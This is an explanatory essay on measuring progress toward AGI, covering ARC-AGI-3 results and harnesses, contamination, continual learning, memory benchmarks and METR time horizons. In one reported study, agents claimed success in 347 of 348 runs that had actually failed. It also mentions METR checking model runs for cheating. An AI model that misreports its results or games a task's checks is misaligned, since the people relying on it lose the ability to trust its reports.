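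A deeper objection is that a test designed for people may measure something else in a machine. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives a good example, although Khoja co-wrote the definition and defends it. Raven's Progressive Matrices is a reasoning test in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern. Most people do better on it than the models of 2025 did. But when each problem was described to the models in words, the best of them scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people, so the visual version was mostly testing how well the models could interpret images.

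Burnell and colleagues call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. They propose using several tasks for each ability, in different formats, and keeping the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions to detect when a model has merely seen the answers.

Another, more basic reply is that the list can serve simply as a checklist of things an educated adult can do. The theory's groups of abilities come from differences between people, but a checklist doesn't require machines to differ from one another in the same ways. If a system can't recall yesterday's conversation, that is a gap whether or not its abilities have a human structure. This reply works for single items on the list, but it gives no reason to expect that the total, like a person's score on an intelligence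 test, would predict much else.

Tools complicate the scoring further because they can make up for a weak ability. A model with poor recall can search the web, and one that stores no new memories can reread a long record of earlier work in its context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they give a false impression of generality. Rereading everything takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and does not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Web search does not replace a model's memory of its own interactions with people.

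People rely on tools too. The paper's own rules on them are mixed, with web search off for common-sense questions and on for current affairs. Burnell and colleagues have a fairer rule, which is to give the people in the comparison the same tools as the machine. If both have a notebook, the test shows whether the machine uses it as well as a person would.

Burnell and colleagues also have ten categories, but they don't add up the scores. They would rate a system in each category by the share of people it outperforms. Their list includes attention, social cognition, and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking), none of which has its own ten-point category in the other scheme. A system below the human median in even one category would probably struggle with some real tasks, however well it did in the others. Separate ratings are more informative than a total, but in March 2026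 the method was still largely a plan, because good tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition were lacking.

### Points are not months

GPT-5's score of 57% put it a little over halfway to AGI in points, but the score does not show how much work or time remained. Khoja and Hiscott sorted the missing points by the kind of advance each would need. They expected ordinary research and engineering to supply everything except the ability to store memories, which they thought would take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. If they are right, the ten points for storing memories could be harder to gain than the other 33 together.

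Khoja and Hiscott's evidence is stronger for some abilities than for others. On part of a spatial reasoning test, OpenAI's models scored 43.8% in May 2024 and 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models gave far fewer, so the problem can evidently be fixed. On a test of judging whether the events in a video are physically possible, however, the best models did only slightly better than guessing. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to solve this too, because general progress tends to improve most abilities. They may be right, but they were hoping for this more than inferring it from evidence.

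The 30 points that separate GPT-4 from GPT-5 are also a poor guide to how fast later models will improve. Ten of them came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero because the version tested could not handle pictures or sound, and developers can add each new kind of input only once. The scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change, and these three abilities account for 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. Anyone who extends a straight line through the two totals is assuming that these abilities are about to start improving at the average rate.

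Khoja nevertheless forecast a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja reported more confidence in the forecast because of newer models. However, a model could reach 95% while earning only half the points for storing memories.

### An index without a finishing line

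The research group Epoch AI takes a statistical approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many separate benchmarks. The method belongs to item-response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark at the same time. In a simple form, a model of ability *C* has an expected score of

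1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *k* describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. If *k*(*C* − *D*) is 2, it is about 88%. A computer then looks for the values that best fit all the published results.

An index like this can compare models that never took the same test. Most older benchmarks are saturated, meaning the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish them, so researchers replace these benchmarks with harder ones. The index links the old and new tests through models that took both.

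But the scale has no natural zero and no top. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Doroshenko reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had the highest score of ten models on Anthropic's own version of the index, at 159.2. That score ranks the model above the other nine but doesn't measure what fraction of the way to AGI it has come.

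Researchers could try to mark the human level by giving people the same benchmarks. But a single scale assumes that tasks have roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone, and many tasks are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. The average adult would score far below a leading model of 2026 on an index made up mostly of research mathematics, but might score well above it on one made up of tasks like remembering what a colleague said last week.

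## Can AI learn an unfamiliar task as efficiently as a person?

A total score shows what a system can already do, but people also constantly learn new things, often from a few examples. The best systems of late 2026 can learn a short, unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer moves than a typical person who finishes it. Over a lifetime, however, people learn more efficiently, since developers train a language model on well over 100,000 times as many words as a child hears.

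### Skill relative to experience

Chollet's 2019 paper, which defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, also gives a formula for it. Without its technical detail, the formula averages this quantity over a range of tasks:

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is difficult when the situations a system must handle differ greatly from those it practised on. Prior knowledge counts only if it helps with the task, so a model that has read a million recipes is not penalised for that when it learns a card game. Chollet defined these terms using the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs. No general method can find those programs, so nobody can calculate the formula exactly.

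Chollet's practical substitute was a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1, designed so that everyone starts with the same relevant knowledge. The puzzles require only "core knowledge", such as simple counting, basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. Children typically have this knowledge before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Every puzzle follows a different rule, which is meant to make practice useless.

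### From grids to games

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule that turns one into the other, such as colouring in every enclosed space, and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models also did badly until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3 then scored 87.5% in late 2024. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether this score showed that o3 was intelligent or that ARC-AGI-1 was a poor test of intelligence. People have asked much the same question about each later version of the test.

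ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complicated, with several steps or symbols whose meaning the test-taker has to infer. People need about five minutes per puzzle, up from 30 seconds for the earlier ones. ARC Prize's website gives an average human score of 60%, though *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that it is unclear which puzzles this covers. GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% by November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

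In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, which ARC Prize describes in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. No instructions explain what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

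### Learning one game

In cd82, one of the public games, the player has a container, some paint and a small picture in the top left corner of the screen. The only way to learn what the keys do is to press them. One key turns the container and another dips it in the paint. The player also has to guess the goal, and the picture looks like something to copy. The player then has to work out that the direction of the container determines where the paint goes. After that, the player can plan, turning the container to match the picture before dipping it.

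Eight of the eleven people who tried cd82 finished it. Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's leading models in spring 2026, scored zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning. Within six moves, Opus had found out what both keys did, but it never combined the two facts to work out how to copy the picture. GPT-5.5 mistook cd82 for a game about sand or spreading colours.

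Completing a level does not always show understanding either. In another game, Opus completed the first level in 37 moves with the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rules, which involved pushing and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered.

Partly because luck can be enough to pass an early level, later levels count for more, with the fifth worth five times as much as the first. The score for a level is

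(*h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the number of moves made by the median person who completed the level and *a* is the number the system made. If the person needed 20 moves, a system that took 40 scores 25%, and one that took 200 scores 1%. Beating the human figure earns a small, capped bonus. Only moves count, so a system can think for as long as it likes between them. The score therefore measures how much experience a system needs and ignores how much computing it uses.

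### Eight months of scores

ARC Prize tests the companies' models on 55 unpublished games. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, the four leading models ARC Prize tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The table shows the best of those four scores and some later results.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
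| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the standard-harness scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than both on the same harness, at about 80%.

Skill at the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 did not carry over to the games in ARC-AGI-3. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the puzzles and only 7.8% on the games. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called the 7.8% terribly low, but also astonishingly high because GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% a few months earlier. His guess that reaching 50% would now depend more on better software around the model than on greater intelligence turned out to be at least half right.

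### What the harness changes

OpenAI examined the 7.8% in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and kept only a record of the moves with brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about forty screens would reach the limit. The model therefore had to figure out the game again on every move, and in a long game it had to do so without some of its earlier observations.

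OpenAI then ran the model with its reasoning kept and older material summarised rather than deleted. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair.

Since September, ARC Prize has published results from both its standard harness and the provider's own. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the visible notes it selects. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. Keeping a record of earlier work evidently raised its score more than reasoning longer about each move.

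The provider's harness is fairer for comparing a model with people, who also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Playing in the standard harness is more like playing with amnesia and a notepad. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should succeed in the standard harness. That is a reasonable demand, because a person who expected to forget everything would take careful notes.

Models should be compared using the same harness. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web made this comparison too, then corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in two months.

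Some harnesses give the model a method as well as a memory. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. They reported scores of 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 99% with two Claude models, without changing any weights. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reported 99.95% with Claude Opus 5.

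These figures call for some caution because Zeng and colleagues used the public games, which are easier than the private ones, and replayed low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting, keeping the better result. Success on one game may also be a poor predictor of success on the next. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

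Still, writing down a theory and testing it is a good approach to any game. Models in mid-2026 seem to have had most of the abilities needed to learn these games, but they often failed to combine them unless the harness made them.

Astra needed less guidance. In the replays, ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact notation for each game's state and for its own plans. When ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols. It also checked its predictions against what happened.

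### How well people did

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried. ARC Prize paid the players, nearly 500 members of the public, to spend 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco, and gave them $5 extra for each game they finished.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. Alberto's statement that people reliably score above 90% is therefore wrong, at least for first-time players.

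Lack of effort probably explains some of the failures. Among unsuccessful attempts that ended within 20 minutes, the median lasted 4.7 minutes, and $5 is a weak incentive to continue. The 42% may therefore understate what determined people could do.

With the provider's harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, so it is harder to beat than the median of everyone who tried. It is also imprecise for the last level of some games, which only two or three people completed, but Astra's lead is too large and consistent to be explained by that imprecision. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even after it could finish the games, and concedes that it was wrong.

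Human testers cost much less than Astra. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted. If people finish the private games as often as the public ones, that comes to roughly $35 per success, including the bonus, or about a tenth of Astra's cost per game.

ARC Prize also calculates that the electricity to run a human brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. This figure is of little use for comparing efficiency because it sets the cost of the brain's energy against the price a company charges for its model.

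### Did the models practise on similar games?

A reader commenting on Alberto's article suspected that developers would reach 100% by building large collections of similar games and training on them. In Chollet's formula, this training would count as prior knowledge and lower the result. The ARC-AGI-3 score would not reflect this training, because it is based only on the moves a system makes during the test.

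Something like this probably happened with the earlier puzzles. ARC-AGI stores colours as numbers. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours, yet the model correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta in its reasoning. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. They think this helped models on the first two versions of the benchmark, but they can't say how much it helped or whether developers included the material on purpose.

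Practice of this kind is easy to automate. A developer can have a model invent puzzles and solve them, check the answers with a program, and then train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of repetitions, the model can have practiced so many kinds of puzzle that few in the test are new to it.

ARC Prize deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. It also compared games with one another. Two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Training on the 25 public games would therefore not be enough, though a rich company could commission thousands of new games to train on.

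The harness experiments are better evidence against the suspicion. GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly in the official test that its developers probably did not train it heavily on such games. Yet it reached 95% on the public games when Zeng and colleagues made it write out the rules. If they are right, models already had much of the necessary ability before Astra.

ARC Prize's contest for open-source systems shows how much special preparation can achieve. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using a compressed open model on a single graphics card. The agent learned each game as it played by keeping files of confirmed rules, rejected theories and useful scripts, without training its weights on the test games. But Frieder designed the whole system for the contest and credits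 the result to many separate choices, so some of the intelligence behind the score belongs to the designer, as with Deep Blue.

Special practice may well have raised the leading models' scores, and outsiders can't tell by how much. It probably doesn't account for most of the rise from under 1%, given what older models could do with a better harness.

Even an honest score of 100% would cover only a limited kind of learning, which is why ARC Prize does not count it as proof of AGI. The games are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and each has a fixed goal. ARC Prize also designed them so that a person could finish within about 20 minutes. In a new job, by contrast, colleagues may react differently to the same request on different days, and it can take months to find out whether a decision was a good one.

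### Learning over a lifetime

Astra learned each game from very little experience of that game, but only after an enormous amount of training. A child hears about two to seven million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of twelve. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is at least 130,000 times as many as a child hears by that age.

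This is why Bach objects to systems that have to read the whole internet. On this view, a model that learns a new game quickly is drawing on a huge amount of earlier learning, and it began to learn efficiently only very late in the process.

A common reply is that the comparison leaves out evolution, which has shaped a baby's brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a model starts from random weights. On this view, a model's training corresponds to evolution and upbringing together, and the child's 100 million words are only the last small part of the equivalent training.

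The reply is fair about core knowledge, since a baby may not have to learn from scratch that objects persist. But evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so it stores at most about 750 megabytes, while the weights of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. The genome also contains no English, chemistry or contract law, which people have to learn after birth. Evolution seems to have given people mostly a very good way of learning, which Bach thinks the models lack.

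Besides hearing words, children see and touch the things people are talking about, and they can ask questions. This must help, but sight can't be the main explanation, because children born blind also learn to talk without hearing trillions of words.

How much this inefficiency matters depends on the subject. A company can train a model once and run millions of copies, whereas every lawyer has to go through law school. If there is plenty of text to learn from, inefficient learning mainly costs money. It is a more serious limit in a new field, or in a craft that people learn by watching, because the text a model needs may not exist.

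In a related argument, Chollet and colleagues say that current AI reasons reliably only where its training covers the subject well and something can check its answers, while human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. This overstates how general human reasoning is, since a brilliant chess player may reason badly about tax. Their argument also predates Astra's results on games that were meant to be unfamiliar. But they are surely right that people need much less preparation than AI does to become useful in a new subject.

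Some researchers are using the ARC puzzles to find out how little data a neural network needs. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has only 76,000 weights and is not trained before the test. For each puzzle, it starts with random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone, looking for the shortest description of the examples. The idea is that a rule that describes the examples very briefly is probably right. CompressARC solves 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

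Other small networks do better by learning from many puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, with seven million weights, repeatedly revises its answer and scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde got almost the same results by training a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles. Faisal reports that a network of 76 million weights trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 by December 2026.

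These results support Bach's view that a system can learn abstract rules without reading the internet. But the networks are narrow AI that can only solve grid puzzles. Their designers also built in some useful knowledge. CompressARC, for example, automatically treats a puzzle and its mirror image alike.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that reaching high accuracy on the grid puzzles was now mainly an engineering problem, but solving them efficiently still required new scientific ideas. They were soon proved right about accuracy, as the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in their open-source contest rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The small networks trained from scratch remained far behind.

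## Can AI keep what it learns?

Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game as it plays, but playing does not change its weights. Unless software saves those rules, Astra has to work them out again the next day. AI products in 2026 save information between sessions, mostly as written notes. Notes preserve facts well, but so far they have not let a model get better at a job with experience the way a person does, and they can mislead the model once the facts change.

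### The thousandth session

Most generative AI systems in commercial use do not update their weights while they work, as S&P Global (2026) pointed out in February.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, compares this with hiring a video editor. After six months, a human editor understands what the host likes and what works for the audience, and has become better at editing. A model that begins its thousandth session with an empty context window is only as good at the job as it was in its first, even if it started out better than the human editor.

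In the ten-ability score, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero out of ten points for storing memories. Four of those points are for associations, such as remembering the name of someone met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet in a style introduced this week. Three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and events, and three are for exact recall, such as repeating a shopping list.

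A model with a file of notes can easily recall a shopping list, so a current product would score zero only if the testers ignored its notes. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory might instead be an add-on module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

### Why new training damages old skills

The obvious way to build such a memory is to keep training the model on each day's work. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new ruins what it could do before, whereas people forget gradually. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and it still happens in large language models.

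A very small network can show how it happens. Suppose a shop wants to give trade customers a 10% discount and the public none. Its network has three weights: one applies to every customer, one only to trade customers and one only to the public. The discount is the sum of the two weights that apply to the customer. The shop trains the network on trade customers first, then on the public.

| Stage | Shared weight | Trade weight | Public weight | Trade discount | Public discount |
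|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| After training on trade customers | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| After training on the public | 2.5 | 5 | −2.5 | 7.5% | 0% |

In the first stage, the shared weight and the trade weight have equal influence on the answer, so training raises both by 5. Raising the shared weight also wrongly gives the public a 5% discount. The second stage corrects this by lowering the shared weight and the public weight by 2.5 each. The trade discount then drops to 7.5%, although no training example had a lower trade discount.

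The network could have got both discounts right by keeping the shared weight at 5 and lowering the public weight to −5. Training missed this solution because the second stage penalised only errors about the public, so changing the shared weight carried no penalty of its own. In a language model, changing any one weight can affect many tasks.

The standard remedy is replay, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. If the shop keeps switching between the two kinds of customer, the remaining error halves at each switch and both discounts soon come out right. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) reports that replay nearly eliminated forgetting in a language model with two billion weights. However, replay requires keeping the old data, which privacy rules may forbid.

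Other methods try to protect the weights that matter for earlier tasks. In the shop example, freezing the shared weight after the first stage would have worked. Knowing which weights to protect is much harder in a large model, but *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found that forgetting was concentrated in the part of the output layer that handles tokens the new training text rarely contains. A small change to how training adjusts that layer removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven test settings, with models of up to 12 billion weights.

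The source of the new examples also affects how much a model forgets. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that training on text the model didn't write tends to pull it far from its existing behaviour. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own better attempts, causes less forgetting. Some of the apparent loss is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it correctly to the task.

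Developers can therefore fine-tune a model every few months without wrecking it. But this is a clumsy way to teach it a particular job, since they must first collect examples or build practice tasks with a way to score them. Patel's editors improved by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, without anyone designing a training course for each part of their work.

Test-time training is quicker. It adjusts a model's weights during use, on the material the model is handling. However, it counts as lasting learning only if the system keeps the changes. CompressARC, for example, keeps nothing from one puzzle to the next, so solving one doesn't make it better at the next.

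Some researchers think lasting weight updates are within reach. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience (Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*). *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* argues that recent research has brought this kind of learning closer than most people assume.

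### Saving text instead

Current products mostly avoid the problem by saving text instead of updating the model's weights. The simplest method is never to clear the context window. Someone who reads and writes 30,000 tokens (roughly 22,000 words) a day at work would take 500 working days to fill a 15-million-token window. A window that size could hold far more than six months of a job, if the job consists mainly of text and the model can still find what matters in the window.

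Models learn within a session. When Patel wrote an essay with one, the first few paragraphs it wrote were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it the result. Its suggestions then became good, but by the end of the session it had lost what it had learned about his style.

When a context window fills up, the software can compact it by replacing the older text with a summary. The summary may leave out important details, because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid improvements that had taken a lot of work because the summary had left out the reasons for them.

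An agent can also write notes to a file and read them in later sessions. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a software project had two login modules that looked equally suitable. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code showed which. Without a note from an earlier session, the agents judged the modules equally good and guessed wrong every time. They never chose the wrong one when they had the note. A small model benefited as much as a leading one, because neither could work out the team's decision from the code.

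Once there are too many notes to reread, the software can search them and retrieve the ones that most resemble the current task. This fails when the most useful note doesn't resemble the task. Turning the notes into general advice doesn't reliably help either. In *Memory Tax* (2026), which used a small model, such advice could beat retrieving similar past tasks when the agent worked on websites, but several methods of producing it did worse than retrieval when the agent had to use software tools.

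### Do agents improve with experience?

Recalling a fact is easier than getting better at a job. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing whether an agent has learned by comparing its performance on matched tasks with that of the same agent after a memory reset. Without this comparison, a very capable model could look like a good learner even if it learned nothing.

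*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in six fields, including programming, poker and sales forecasting. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar shopping database with cryptic column names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that remembers such quirks needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

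The measure of learning is the normalised gain:

(average score with memory − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

If an agent scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, the gain is 15/60, or 25%. The table shows the results for two models from early 2026.

| What the agent keeps | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 25.4% | 20.1% |
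| The conversation, compacted when necessary | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Items retrieved from a store | – | 20.2% |
| Its own notes | 18.2% | 7.8% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole conversation beats purpose-built memory systems. This is a little too strong, because most of the margins of error are between three and nine points, and with GPT-5.4, retrieval did as well as keeping the whole conversation. Each task also had only tens of items, which is when keeping everything works best. Keeping everything might not be possible after a thousand sessions.

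The agents' mistakes are more worrying than the averages. They often kept an early wrong conclusion even after feedback contradicted it. In a task about disease studies, the best system learned almost nothing, although experts had judged the underlying pattern learnable.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to a real job. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another. In one task, a chip engineer lists the bug fixes that affect a company's processor, then uses the list to diagnose a fault, repair the design, check its security and warn customers. A submission has to meet every requirement on a checklist that often has 25 or more items, and an agent that fails an assignment cannot go on to the next.

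The best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments, and it completed all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks. It got a second try at each assignment it failed, with a hint about what was wrong. Across all the systems, these second tries added a median of only 5.3 percentage points. These rules are harsh, and plenty of competent people would miss an item. The completion rate also depends on both skill and learning, so it doesn't measure how much the agents gained from earlier assignments.

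Every system in both tests had fixed weights, so the results are evidence about notes, summaries and long contexts. They don't bear on whether Sutton is right about updating weights.

### Outdated experience

Experience can also make an agent worse. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simple task, such as adding a meeting to a calendar, and then a similar one after the software had changed without warning. In one case, the calendar's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The description given to the agent listed the new name, but an agent that had succeeded before often kept using the old one. The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and saved a meeting with no participants.

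In another set of trials, the meaning of a number changed and the instructions did not explain it. For instance, priority 1 might switch from highest to lowest. Agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time. Experience raised this to 100% if the software had stayed the same, but lowered it to 23% if the software had changed.

The agents rarely noticed that they had failed. When full instructions were available, they reported success in 347 of the 348 runs that failed because of outdated experience. Telling the agents that the software had been updated barely helped. Checking the saved result helped, but more than doubled the number of times the model had to run.

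Xu and colleagues mostly used small, cheap models, so leading models may do better. People also stick to familiar methods for too long, but they usually find out when something has gone wrong. For example, someone who forgot to send invitations to a meeting would notice when nobody came.

### Is this the main remaining barrier?

Patel thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make many small improvements, and that raw intelligence matters less. Users can't teach a model this way because they can only rewrite its instructions. He therefore expected that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

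Patel compares the problem to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending the student away at the first mistake, and giving written advice to the next student, who has never played. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way. But the analogy understates the models' ability, since they are not beginners at most office work. A better comparison is a hospital staffed entirely by experienced temporary doctors, each of whom works one shift and leaves notes for the next. Patients would get decent care, and the notes would cover allergies and test results, but the doctors would find it much harder to pass on the sense that a particular patient is about to get sicker.

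*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces another argument, which Patel made later. AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't. But training models beforehand can be useful even if they will soon learn on the job. Medical students learn a great deal before they reach a ward and still learn on the job afterwards, and companies may want to sell useful models in the meantime.

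The usual reply is that memory doesn't need a breakthrough. *When Memories Get Good* argues that models are getting better at using notes and long contexts, and that companies already train them to write good summaries. It argues that continued improvement should make learning through notes and context quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that learning within the context window might be enough. The login-module test supports this view, as does Astra's much higher score on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its reasoning.

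Better models don't always make better use of memory. *REM* (2026) gave five programming models a record of earlier experience. The three weaker models solved between one and four percentage points more of the problems, but the two strongest solved fewer, with Claude Opus 4.8 falling from 47.5% to 39.4%. The record probably distracted them from faults they would have found on their own. Each model was run only once, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern is the opposite of what optimists expect, which is that stronger models will gain more from memory.

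In *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects on different grounds. He argues that even models that never learned on the job would transform the economy, because people would reorganise work around what the models can do. That is quite plausible, but economic effects don't settle whether such a model would be an AGI, and it would not be one under any definition that requires learning as people do.

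Early in 2026, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026). In October, *Continual Learning Exam* still described the memory of Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as predefined procedures for saving notes and reusable skills, with some freedom for the agent to choose what to keep. This is much better than retaining nothing between sessions, but few employers would be satisfied with a person who learned only this way.

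Patel's podcast offers limited evidence of how far such products have come. In 2025 he rated models five out of ten at picking clips from his interviews. By September 2026, according to a sponsor's message accompanying his *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), his team was using an agent called Grok Bot to suggest clips and edits, aided by a file of his preferences. An advertisement is a poor guide to quality, and a file of preferences is the kind of written instruction he had found inadequate. The agent evidently saves his editors some work, but he still employs them.

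## How long and how reliably can AI work without help?

By late 2026, the best models had roughly an even chance of completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a working week. They did much worse at ordinary office work. When Epoch AI gave leading models the kinds of work its employees do, everything they produced needed revision or was unusable. Much of the difference comes from whether a computer can check the answer, because models can use the results of those checks to correct their mistakes.

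### Measuring difficulty in human time

The evaluation nonprofit METR introduced the best-known measure of unaided AI work, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It reflects the task's difficulty, not how long the model runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

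METR first pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. METR then runs the model six times on each task and checks the results for cheating.

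A long task has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. Repairing a complicated program can be a long task, because each repair may expose another fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones would understand.

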